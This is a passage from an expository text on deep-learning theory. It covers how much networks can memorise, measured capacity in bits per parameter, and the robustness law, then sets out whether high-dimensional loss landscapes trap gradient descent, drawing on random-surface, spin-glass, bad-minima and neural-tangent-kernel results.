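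The experiment is now ten years old, and its main finding has held up well enough that researchers use random data as a standard way to measure capacity. The result attracted attention because learning theorists had tended to explain good test results by limits on what a model could fit. It supports the geometric explanation by showing that ordinary training can reach a memorising solution, but it doesn't show that the number of dimensions is the reason.

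### Which patterns a network fits first

A network that can memorise noise might be memorising real data in the same way. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When they replaced the inputs with noise, the examples differed no more than they would by chance. A pure lookup table would have no easy examples, so the network must have been using patterns that many real images share.

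Adding examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data. This is expected if the network has to store each noisy example separately, while a new real example mostly repeats what it has already learned. When the training data mixed real examples with noise, networks learned the simple patterns first and fitted the noise later.

*Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey, concludes that later studies support this order and gives a plausible mechanism. Early in training, the gradients from wrongly labelled examples point in inconsistent directions and largely cancel, while those from examples with a shared pattern add up.

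However, whether a network memorises before it learns the rule depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on division in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock). They trained the networks on half of all possible problems and tested them on the other half. The smaller networks that managed the task learned the rule without first memorising the training problems, even when they had room to do so. On most of the versions tested, larger networks fitted the training problems first and solved the new ones only later. Song and Ye's explanation is that larger networks do both faster, but memorisation speeds up more.

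### How much a parameter stores

Capacity can be measured in bits as well as in labels. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random text. Each training sequence had 64 tokens (the words or word fragments a model processes), each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and no pattern would help a model predict them.

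A trained model assigns a probability to each sequence, and by a standard result in information theory, a sequence with probability P can be compressed into about −log₂P bits. If a model reduces a sequence from 704 bits to 100, it must have stored 604 bits about it. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the sequences and repeated the measurement with larger and larger data sets. The total grew with the data at first, then levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity.

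Measured capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter across models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The largest model in the paper's table, with 6.86 million parameters, stored 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 random sequences. Most of these models kept each parameter as a 16-bit number. Using 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training leaves most of the extra precision unused, unlike the constructions that encode a whole function in the digits of one weight.

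Other measurements give lower figures:

| What the network stored | Bits per parameter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Random token sequences | about 3.6 | Morris and colleagues |
| Facts, each seen 1,000 times | about 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Facts, each seen 100 times | about 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Random labels, small transformers | about 0.785 | Song and Ye |

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) quotes the two figures for facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the rest of a language model unchanged. It found 2.00 bits per parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All such figures are lower bounds, since longer or better training might store more. They differ by a factor of almost five, so there is no single constant, but none is far from the two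 bits per weight of a single threshold unit.

Song and Ye found that the number of training passes needed to memorise random labels depended almost entirely on how much of the network's capacity the labels would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes when the labels fill a tenth of that capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. This may help to explain the small slowdown on CIFAR-10. Its 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each parameter of the small Inception network. If that network could store 0.785 bits per parameter, the labels filled only about an eighth of its capacity.

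Many data sets are far too large to memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 language model that has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If the tokens were random and carried 11 bits each, they would come to 165 trillion bits, and storing them would take about 46 trillion parameters. Real text is much more predictable. But even if the model knew the language so well that each token held only one bit of surprise, the total would be 15 trillion bits, about 520 times its capacity. (This assumes that a figure measured on small models also holds for large ones.)

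Even a data set containing only facts can be too large for a model to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes through the data.

So the guarantee that a network can fit any table does not cover the training of such a language model. The model has 8 billion dimensions, but only one parameter for every 1,875 tokens. Any success on its training text as a whole must therefore come mostly from regularities in the text.

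### The price of a smooth fit

A memorising network's output may also be very jagged. In the example with three points on a line, the slopes between the bends are 2, −4 and 6, and every further alternation between 1 and 0 would make the next slope steeper. Two nearly identical inputs could then get very different scores.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how many parameters it takes to avoid this. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Their theorem says that any model that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level has, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

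L ≥ √(nd/p)

where n is the number of examples, d the input dimension and p the number of parameters. With about n parameters, L must therefore be at least about √d. To keep it at a fixed size, p must be at least about n times d.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the parameters must not be extremely large, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. Second, the labels must contain noise that the inputs can't predict, because otherwise the true rule might itself be smooth and representable with few parameters. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, for example, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends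 the result to inputs without this property.

The proof is easiest to follow when each label is 1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. By isoperimetry, the values of a fixed function with slope at most L are so concentrated that it can't be near 1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. For at least one of the two labels, the function is near that label on a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so it fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can compute only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that any of them fits is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

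The bound is nearly the best possible. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere lie far apart, so a model can store all n inputs with their labels and put a gentle bump over each one. This takes n(d + 1) numbers. For the sevens and ones, that is 785,000, ten times the number of parameters in the example network.

But real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST only slightly above 10, and at that value the example network would have more than enough parameters. Using effective dimensions between 15 and 150, they predict that a smooth fit to all of MNIST needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks became robust to small changes in the images at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. They call this comparison highly speculative, and it has several mismatches, such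 as a different measure of distance.

If the law applies to practical networks, some of their surplus parameters are useful, because a network with only enough parameters to memorise noisy data can't fit the data smoothly. But the law gives only a lower bound on the number of parameters a smooth fit needs. A network with n times d parameters may still fit the same data with a very jagged function, and the theorem doesn't determine which function training will produce.

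### What a fitted table leaves open

Cover observed in 1964 that fitting the examples often leaves the label of a new input undecided. He called a new point ambiguous if some weights that fit all the examples give it the label yes and others give it the label no. For example, with the product feature included, the score at the centre of the square is always the average of the scores at the four corners. Unless all four corners have the same label, some weights that fit every corner make that average positive and others make it negative. The centre is therefore ambiguous for 14 of the 16 labellings.

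More examples reduce the ambiguity slowly. For a unit with many weights, a new point is ambiguous for almost all the labellings the unit can fit until there are more than two examples per weight. With four examples per weight, it is still ambiguous for about a third of them. These figures are for random labels. Cover noted that they leave out two things that could help in practice: real examples tend to cluster by category, and some training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the categories.

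The theorem that shows a model with surplus parameters can fit its training data also implies that the data don't determine its predictions on new inputs. Take a model with more independent features than examples, and add one new image to its 1,000 training examples, labelled first as a 7 and then as a 1. If the new image's row of features is independent of the other rows, the model can fit the data with either label, so the original 1,000 labels are equally compatible with both. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that any data set has many perfect fits that disagree about unseen inputs.

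## The argument that high-dimensional training does not get stuck

If a network has enough parameters for its training set, some setting of its weights fits the data. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training found such weights even when the labels were random. The geometric explanation is that training can move in so many directions that at least one should reduce the loss. Whether this is right depends on how one counts the directions and whether the count predicts where training ends up.

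### Coin flips and random matrices

At a critical point all the slopes are zero, so whether the loss rises or falls nearby depends on its curvature. The Hessian, a p-by-p table of the loss's second derivatives, determines p perpendicular directions, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. A short step of length v in one of these directions changes the loss by about ½λv². The point is a local minimum if all p eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some are negative.

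If the signs of the eigenvalues are independent coin flips, as in the calculation from *LDL 2*, the chance that all p of them are positive is 2⁻ᵖ. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten parameters, and about 1 in 10²³⁶⁶¹ for the 78,601 parameters of the sevens-and-ones network.

The eigenvalues of a matrix depend on each other, though, even if its entries are independent. Suppose the Hessian is a symmetric matrix of random numbers drawn from bell curves centred on zero. With two parameters, its eigenvalues are m + r and m − r, where m is the average of the two diagonal entries, and r grows with the size of the off-diagonal entry and with the difference between the diagonal ones. Both eigenvalues are positive only if m is greater than r. In the standard version of this model, that happens about 15% of the time, compared with 25% if their signs were independent coin flips.

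Dean and Majumdar showed in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* that, for large p, the chance that every eigenvalue is positive falls roughly as exp(−0.27p²) (the exact coefficient is (ln 3)/4). They treat the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line that repel one another. Left alone, the charges spread out evenly on both sides of zero. Squeezing them all onto the positive side takes energy that grows with the number of pairs, which is proportional to p². For the sevens-and-ones network, the odds against a minimum would be a number with about 737 million digits.

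### Random landscapes

Neither calculation describes an actual surface, because the Hessian at a critical point isn't an arbitrary random matrix. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied random surfaces whose heights vary smoothly from point to point and follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero. Physicists use such surfaces to model glasses and other disordered materials.

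On these surfaces, curvature depends on height. Where the surface is far below average, all the eigenvalues tend to be higher. Shifting them up together is much less improbable than confining them to the positive half of their usual range, so Bray and Dean find that minima are far more common than the random-matrix estimate implies. By their formulas, about e⁻ᵖ of all critical points are minima. For ten parameters that is roughly 1 in 22,000, whereas the random-matrix estimate, exp(−0.27p²), gives about 1 in a trillion. The simpler coin-flip estimate is more accurate here than the random-matrix one.

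Height also determines how many directions lead down from a typical critical point. At average height, half of them do. The share falls as the surface gets lower, until it reaches zero at a threshold below which almost all critical points are minima. Bray and Dean's formulas give the following figures for a random surface with as many parameters as the sevens-and-ones network:

| Depth below average height, as a share of the threshold depth | Share of directions leading down | Number of such directions |
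|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 39,300 |
| 50% | 20% | 15,400 |
| 90% | 1.9% | 1,500 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

Critical points far from this curve become exponentially rare as p grows. So on such a surface, a critical point with a high loss almost certainly has thousands of downward directions. This is a much better argument than the coin-flip one, because it derives the link between loss and downward directions instead of assuming that signs are random.

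But a typical minimum can be much worse than the best one. In Bray and Dean's formulas, the typical height of a minimum does not depend on the size of the region considered, whereas the lowest point of a random surface gets lower as the region grows. In a very large region, a typical minimum therefore lies well above the lowest one. Below a certain size, the region almost surely contains no minima at all.

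Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, prove that the arrangement of critical points depends on how fast the region's volume grows with the dimension. In one regime, the average number of critical points shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises. In a second, there is a critical height. For any level above that height, the number of critical points below the level grows exponentially, however many downward directions they have. A layered structure, in which the number of downward directions matters, appears only in a third regime. A large p is therefore not enough to establish the favourable picture, even for random surfaces.

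### From random surfaces to networks

A neural network's loss comes from a particular architecture and particular data, so it is not a random surface. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to measure whether its critical points still follow the same pattern as those of random surfaces.

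They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. To find critical points of every kind, they used Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature. This moves the parameters towards a nearby critical point whether it is a minimum or a saddle, which is a drawback in training but was useful for this search. On MNIST, half of the 200 searches started near points on earlier training runs and half from random weights.

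The critical points lay close to a rising curve, so those with a higher loss had a larger share of downward directions, as on random surfaces. The eigenvalues did not exactly follow the distribution predicted for random surfaces, and many were close to zero. The way the network was prepared before the search may also have biased the sample of critical points, as Bray and Dean had warned about similar studies of glasses. Their own calculation counts every critical point equally, which no search on a network can do.

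Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddles are a serious obstacle to high-dimensional training, although readers often cite this work as evidence that such training is easy. They agreed that minima with a high loss are rare, but argued that wide plateaus surround saddles and slow training down until it seems to have reached a minimum. They expected the problem to get worse with size. On the smallest networks they tested, ordinary stochastic gradient descent did about as well as a method designed to escape saddles, but it did clearly worse on larger ones.

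They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with seven hidden layers. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0. Switching to their saddle-escaping method reduced the error to 0.57, compared with the previous best of 0.69. This suggests that gradient descent had stalled at a point where the error could still be reduced, but not by gradient descent in a reasonable time.

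In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) tried to explain why the loss surfaces of networks should resemble random ones. They wrote a ReLU network's output as a sum over paths, each leading from one input through one unit in every hidden layer to the output. A path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it, or zero if any unit on it is switched off. If we leave out the offsets, the sevens-and-ones network has 784 × 100 = 78,400 paths.

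They then make several simplifying assumptions. They assume that each path gets its own independent random input, although in the real network 100 paths share each pixel. They also assume that every path is switched on with the same probability, independently of the input. In a real network, the image determines which units are on, and all 784 paths through a unit switch together. Finally, they assume that many weights are redundant, that the distinct ones are spread evenly over the network, and that the sum of their squares is fixed. Choromanska and colleagues call these assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Under them, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, which is a physics model of a disordered magnet. Mathematicians had already counted the critical points of this model.

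In that model, all critical points with only a few downward directions lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible loss. Above the band, almost all critical points are saddles with a great many downward directions. For three layers of weights, the formulas give a band whose height is about 1.5% of the gap between the average loss and the lowest possible loss. Gradient descent should fall to roughly the top of the band and stop there. Reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long, because training would have to climb over barriers that grow with the size of the network.

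To test this, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each of several sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on 10 by 10 digit images. They rescaled the final test losses to make the sizes comparable, and found that the losses varied less from network to network at larger sizes. Where they computed the eigenvalues, training had ended at minima or at saddles where the loss decreased in only around 1% of directions. They concluded that poor minima are a problem for small networks and become less important as networks grow.

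The experiment shows that larger networks are more consistent from run to run, but not that their losses are close to the lowest attainable, since 1,000 runs could all stop equally far above it. All these networks were also smaller than the sevens-and-ones network.

A more basic problem with the theory is that its simplifications remove the labels from the random part of the formula, so the landscape is statistically the same for true labels, random labels or any other target. The model therefore can't explain why training succeeds on one target and fails on another. It also predicts that large networks stop short of the global minimum, but the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted their training data almost perfectly, which means their loss came close to zero, the lowest value it could take. Something the spin-glass model leaves out must have made those networks easier to train.

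In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Oriol Vinyals and Andrew Saxe examined the loss surface more directly. They trained networks in the usual way, then computed the loss along a straight line through parameter space from the random start to the trained setting. In most cases the loss fell steadily along the whole line. This is striking because a straight line across a rugged surface would probably cross some hills. But training had already found the end of the line, so the result provides little evidence about how hard that setting was to find, or whether a much better one existed elsewhere.

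### Rare minima that catch every run

All these arguments count critical points, and a count can be misleading about training. Take a loss that is the average of p separate terms, one for each parameter x, with each term equal to

g(x) = (1 − x²)² for x ≥ 0

g(x) = ½ + ½(1 − x²)² for x < 0

Each term has two wells, a good one at x = 1 with height 0 and a bad one at x = −1 with height ½. The hilltop between them is at x = 0 and has height 1. A point in the full landscape is critical when every parameter is at one of these three positions, so there are 3ᵖ critical points. The minima are the 2ᵖ critical points with no parameter on a hilltop, and only one of them is the global minimum, with every parameter at x = 1.

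With 100 parameters, only a fraction (2/3)¹⁰⁰ of the critical points are minima, or about 1 in 400,000 trillion. Every other critical point has at least one direction in which the loss decreases, so by the counting argument, training should not get stuck.

If gradient descent starts from random values, as likely to be negative as positive, and takes small steps, each parameter moves into the well on its own side and stays there. Every run therefore ends at a minimum (unless some parameter starts at exactly zero), even though minima are so rare. The chance that this minimum is the best one is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because all 100 parameters must start on the good side. On average half of them don't, so the final loss is typically about 0.25, although a loss of 0 is possible.

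Few of the critical points here are minima and many are saddles, but gradient descent moves away from saddles. The basins of the minima, which are the regions from which training leads to them, together cover almost the whole space. The proportion of critical points that are minima doesn't matter, because training doesn't pick a critical point at random.

This landscape also has the features that the experiments on networks found. Critical points with more downward directions have a higher loss, since a saddle with a share α of its parameters on hilltops typically has a loss of 0.25 + 0.75α. Larger versions are more consistent, because the spread of final losses shrinks in proportion to 1/√p. With 78,601 parameters, nearly every run would end within 0.003 of 0.25. The loss also falls steadily along a straight line from the start of any run to its end, even though the run ends in the wrong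 place. So none of these observations can rule out training getting stuck at a poor loss.

The parameters in this example are independent, as the coin-flip argument assumes, although a real network's parameters interact. Even when that assumption holds, the argument includes no information about the size of the basins.

### Bad minima in networks

The opposite example has only two parameters and no traps. Suppose a network computes a·b·x and the target is x, so the loss is (ab − 1)². Its slopes are all zero only where ab = 1, which is a perfect fit, or where a and b are both 0. At a = b = 0, the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so this point is a saddle. Dauphin and colleagues cite a more general result from 1989, when Baldi and Hornik showed that a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function has saddles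 but no bad minima. The form of the function prevents traps here, whether the network is small or large.

With ReLU units, bad minima are easy to construct at any size. If all 100 hidden units of the sevens-and-ones network have offsets so negative that each outputs zero on every training image, small changes to the weights or hidden offsets don't affect the loss. Only the final offset does. With 500 sevens and 500 ones, its best value is 0.5, which gives every image the same score and a loss of 0.25. No small move lowers that loss, although there are 78,601 directions, because 78,600 of them are flat. A random start practically never leads to this minimum, so it is harmless, but it shows that having more directions doesn't guarantee a way to lower the loss.

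Harmful minima exist as well. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) cites data sets constructed by Auer and colleagues (1996) and Swirszcz and colleagues (2016) on which even a single unit has many bad minima. Such a loss can even have the same structure as the separate wells, because a training example with only one non-zero input constrains only one weight, and if every example is like this, the loss splits into one term per weight. For some constructed problems, the probability of starting in a bad basin approaches 1 exponentially fast as the dimension rises.

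These data sets are artificial, so Safran and Shamir chose a problem that should be favourable. One network, the teacher, sums the outputs of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. A second network with the same number of units, the student, has to learn the teacher's function from inputs whose coordinates are each drawn from a bell curve. The loss is the average error over all possible inputs, so there is no shortage of data. The student would have zero loss if its weights matched the teacher's.

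Researchers proved that bad local minima exist for every network size from 6 to 20 units. They ran gradient descent from random starts until it almost stopped at a point where the loss was well above zero and curved upward in every direction. A computer then checked the slopes and curvatures there, using arithmetic that rules out rounding errors. This let them prove that a true local minimum lies very close by and that its loss is also above zero. With fewer than six units, gradient descent always seemed to find a perfect solution.

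In practice, ordinary gradient descent often ended in these minima, and the probability seemed to increase towards 1 as the networks grew. Adding inputs doesn't remove them. Safran and Shamir's proof covers any number of inputs above k, and for a high enough number it covers almost all randomly chosen teachers, not only those with perpendicular weights. For example, a student with 20 units and 784 inputs has 15,680 parameters and still has bad minima.

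This is stronger evidence against the geometric explanation than any artificial data set, because it raises the parameter dimension while keeping the student exactly as large as its teacher. Training then gets stuck more often, when the argument from dimension predicts the reverse. (What did help was giving the student a unit or two more than the teacher, which is a matter of surplus parameters and not of dimension.)

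### How long it takes to leave a saddle

Even when every bad critical point is a saddle, training still has to escape in a practical number of steps. Dauphin and colleagues use the surface 5x² − y², which has a saddle at the origin, as an example. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 shrinks x by 10% per step and increases y by 2%. If y starts at 0.001, it takes about 350 steps to reach 1. On the surface 5x² − 0.01y², y grows by only 0.02% per step and needs about 34,500 steps. Each step moves y in the right direction, but the step's length depends on the curvature, and a network's Hessian has many eigenvalues near zero.

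Some of these plateaus come from symmetry. If two hidden units initially compute nearly the same thing, their gradients are also nearly the same, so training moves them together until a small difference between them grows large. Dauphin and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis by Saad and Solla of a student network learning from a teacher network, in which training spends a long initial phase on such a plateau. Training leaves the plateau when the student's units begin to match different units of the teacher.

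Gradient descent can take far longer to get past a series of saddles than a single one, even when there is a way down at every point of the route. In 2017, Simon Du and colleagues proved that the number of steps can be exponential in the dimension, even from an ordinary random start. Suppose that training has to leave each saddle in a different direction, and starts with the same small displacement in each of those directions. While the displacement needed to leave the current saddle grows, the ones needed at later saddles shrink at the same rate. Each wait is then about twice as long as the one before, so if the first takes 350 steps, the thirtieth takes about 190 billion.

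Du and colleagues also showed that small random pushes prevent this slowdown by keeping the displacement from shrinking to almost nothing. The number of steps then grows only polynomially. Stochastic gradient descent is already somewhat random, so the worst case may be rare in practice. In that case, the noise and the data that produces it partly explain why training does not get stuck. On other targets, such as parity, training can stall even without a chain of saddles.

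### Which landscapes training meets

A defender of the geometric explanation can accept all these examples and reply that the claim covers only the networks engineers build and the data they use, where training rarely seems to get stuck. This reply is reasonable and probably describes much of practice correctly. But it replaces a mathematical argument with an empirical one, because we would have to check that a landscape is of the good kind rather than infer it from the number of parameters.

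Evidence for the reply would have to compare final losses with the lowest attainable loss, not just with one another, because the separate wells also produce runs with similar losses. It would also have to show how much of the space of likely starting points leads to good settings, which a census of critical points doesn't measure. Experiments would have to vary the number of parameters while holding the surplus fixed. Most experiments that enlarge a network on the same data, including those of Choromanska and colleagues, change both, so they can't show which change made the runs more alike. The targets would also need to be more varied than the usual benchmarks.

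The near-perfect fits of Zhang and colleagues meet the first of these requirements for several image networks. They are better evidence that training succeeds than the theory of random surfaces is, but they don't explain why it succeeds.

Spin-glass physicists themselves no longer rely on a simple count. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews work on a network with a single unit whose weights can each be only 1 or −1. Nearly all the weight settings that fit its training data are isolated, far from any other solution, and there are exponentially many local minima where the network still makes training errors. Standard Monte Carlo methods, which change the weights at random and favour lower errors, get trapped in those minima. Other learning algorithms succeed by reaching rare, dense clusters of solutions, which a random sample of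 all solutions would almost never include. Beyond a certain point, learning appears to be hard for these algorithms too.

In this model too, the solutions training finds differ from the typical ones counted, though here the difference helps training. Zecchina and Perrupato still list the effectiveness of simple gradient-based methods among the surprising findings that need more explanation. Their detailed examples restrict weights to two values, so the results don't carry over directly to ordinary networks. They expect that the behaviour of continuous models can be even more complicated.

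## Surplus parameters as the alternative reason that training succeeds

Safran and Shamir's student networks trained more easily with an extra unit or two, which suggests an explanation in which the number of parameters matters only relative to the number of constraints. Under this explanation, a model with three parameters can have plenty while a model with a million has far too few, depending on how many constraints each must satisfy.

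### Two examples and three parameters

Take a linear model with three weights and two examples. The examples have features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their labels are 1 and 2. A perfect fit requires

w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2

Every setting of the form (1 − t, 2 − t, t) satisfies both equations, so the solutions form a straight line in the three-dimensional space of weights.

If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its gradient is always a weighted sum of the two feature lists. Gradient descent from zero can therefore reach only settings of the form a·(1, 0, 1) + b·(0, 1, 1). Just one of these lies on the line, namely (0, 1, 1). It is also the point of the line closest to zero, because the line runs at right angles to both feature lists. From any other start, gradient descent ends at the fit nearest to that start. (Whether a small solution is right on new inputs is a separate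 matter.)

The speed of training depends on the table K of dot products between the feature lists, which has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. If e is the list of the two errors, one step changes it by −ηKe. Each step multiplies the sum of the errors by 1 − 3η and their difference by 1 − η, where 3 and 1 are the eigenvalues of K. With η = 0.1, twenty steps leave 0.08% of the sum and 12% of the difference. In general, a component of the error with eigenvalue λ shrinks to about exp(−ηλt) of its original size after t small steps. All components shrink to zero if every eigenvalue is positive, which requires at least as many weights as examples.

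Suppose a linear model has a million weights, more than 300,000 times as many as the three-weight model, and is trained on ten million examples. K then has ten million eigenvalues, of which at most a million are positive, and the errors in the remaining directions never shrink. If the labels are chosen at random from 1 and −1 with equal probability, even the best weights leave on average at least 90% of the squared error of a model that always outputs zero. The landscape has no bad minima and gradient descent reaches its lowest point, but the model still doesn't fit the labels there.

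### Curved sets of solutions

A network with p parameters and one output also has to solve n equations for n examples, but these equations are nonlinear. According to *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020), exact solutions typically exist when p is larger than n, and they form curved surfaces of dimension p − n. For the sevens-and-ones network, such a surface would have 77,601 dimensions.

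Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, reach a similar conclusion using algebra, after replacing ReLU with a polynomial. Unless the equations contradict each other, their solutions form a set of dimension at least p − n. However, this result allows the weights to be complex numbers. The equation a² + b² = −1 has two unknowns and infinitely many complex solutions, but no real ones, so surplus parameters don't guarantee a fit.

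Liao and Poggio also trained a convolutional network with 188,810 parameters on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Four times, they added a little noise to the trained weights and resumed training, and each time they reached a different solution, as one would expect if the solutions form a continuous set. They encountered no local minima, even when they used the exact gradient over all the images at every step.

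It is less clear that this network had surplus parameters. Liu and colleagues count one equation for each output on each example, which makes 500,000 equations for ten classes, far more than the network's 188,810 parameters. Classification is less demanding, since the right class only needs the highest score, but its constraints are inequalities, which are not as easy to count. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had more than a million parameters each, which is more than even the 500,000 equations.

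A surplus of parameters also changes the shape of the loss around a fit. In the two-parameter network that computes a·b·x, with x as the target, the fits form the curve ab = 1. The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit, but halfway between them ab is about 1.56 and the loss is 0.32, so the loss is not convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss also rises between any two nearby points on the curve, so it isn't convex close to a fit either. Belkin (2021) concludes in *Fit without fear* that convexity can't be the basis for analysing such systems.

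Liu and colleagues replace it with a condition they call PL\*, after the mathematicians Polyak and Łojasiewicz:

‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

for some fixed μ > 0. Wherever this holds, the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero, so there are no bad minima and no saddles. If it holds throughout a large enough ball around the starting point, the ball contains a fit, and gradient descent with suitable steps converges to it exponentially fast. For the squared loss, μ can be the smallest eigenvalue of K, where K now contains the dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different examples. For the a·b network with x = 1, K is the single number a² + b². It is zero only at the saddle a = b = 0.

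With fewer parameters than equations, K always has a zero eigenvalue and PL\* never holds. Liu and colleagues argue by counting dimensions that, with a surplus of parameters, K should have a zero eigenvalue only on a thin part of the parameter space, which becomes thinner as the surplus grows. This argument is a heuristic, and ReLU networks can violate it. For example, K has zero eigenvalues throughout the region where all the hidden units of the sevens-and-ones network are off on every training image. That region has all 78,601 dimensions of the parameter space, so it is not thin. A surplus makes it possible to avoid such regions, but training still has to start outside them.

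Language models often have no surplus parameters. One Llama 3 model, for example, has one parameter for every 1,875 training tokens. Liu and colleagues conjecture that many large systems still behave as if they had surplus parameters until the loss is fairly low, and that training usually stops before the difference matters. This is plausible, but they propose it as a subject for further study.

### Very wide networks

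In a network, K changes as the weights move, so a good K at the start doesn't guarantee a good one later. Very wide networks avoid this problem. Suppose the output is a sum over m hidden units, divided by √m. If all the units move in a helpful direction, each one has to move by only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount. When m is huge, hardly any unit switches on or off on a training example, and the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

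f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is a linear model with p fixed features, which are the slopes of the output with respect to each parameter at the start of training. The rule for the three-weight model therefore applies again. A gradient step moves the parameters by −η times the sum of the training examples' feature lists, each weighted by that example's error. This changes the errors by −ηKe. The component of the error along each eigenvector of K decays as exp(−ηλᵢt), where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. K is called the neural tangent kernel, and this kind of training is called the kernel regime.

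If only the hidden weights change and all inputs have length 1, each entry of K is the dot product of two inputs times the share of units that are on for both. In a very wide network, two images at right angles give K two eigenvalues of ½. For two images six degrees apart, the eigenvalues are about 0.98 and 0.019, so giving the images different labels takes about 51 times as long as changing both scores together. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that noise images are quick to fit because they lie far apart.

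Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide layers, for any finite training time. Later the same year, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a result for networks with one hidden layer of finite width. It covers any bounded labels, provided that no two inputs are parallel. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, the squared training error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t) if the number of hidden units is at least on the order of

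n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K in the limit of infinite width. For 1,000 images and a 10% chance of failure, this comes to at least 1.6 × 10²² units, leaving out the constant, because λ₀ can't exceed ½. The sevens-and-ones network has 100.

In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved that gradient descent fits a deep network to its training data in a polynomial number of steps if the network is wide enough. The required width is also polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two examples. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and might not apply to practical networks.

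These theorems come closer than any count of critical points to proving that large networks can learn any finite table, since they apply to arbitrary labels and to gradient descent from a random start. But they require the width to be large relative to the data, so they don't support an argument based on the absolute number of dimensions. They also give only sufficient conditions, so they can't explain why engineers can train much narrower networks successfully.

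### One extra unit

Safran and Shamir's student networks needed far less width than this. Training got stuck much less often when the student had one unit more than the teacher, and never got stuck when it had two more, for students of up to 20 units. Theory based on a fixed kernel can't account for this. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) cites a proof that such theory can't explain how gradient descent learns even a single ReLU unit, unless the student's size is exponential in the number of inputs.

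They offer a geometric explanation instead. At a bad minimum of the smaller student, two units with weights αw and (1 − α)w can replace one unit with weights w, for some α between 0 and 1. The pair computes exactly what the old unit did, so the loss is the same and all the slopes are still zero. But the two units can now move in opposite directions. Their changes cancel where both are on or both are off, but not quite near the boundary where the old unit switched on, so the pair's output rises slightly there. If the student's output was too low along that boundary, the loss falls, and the former minimum has become a saddle.

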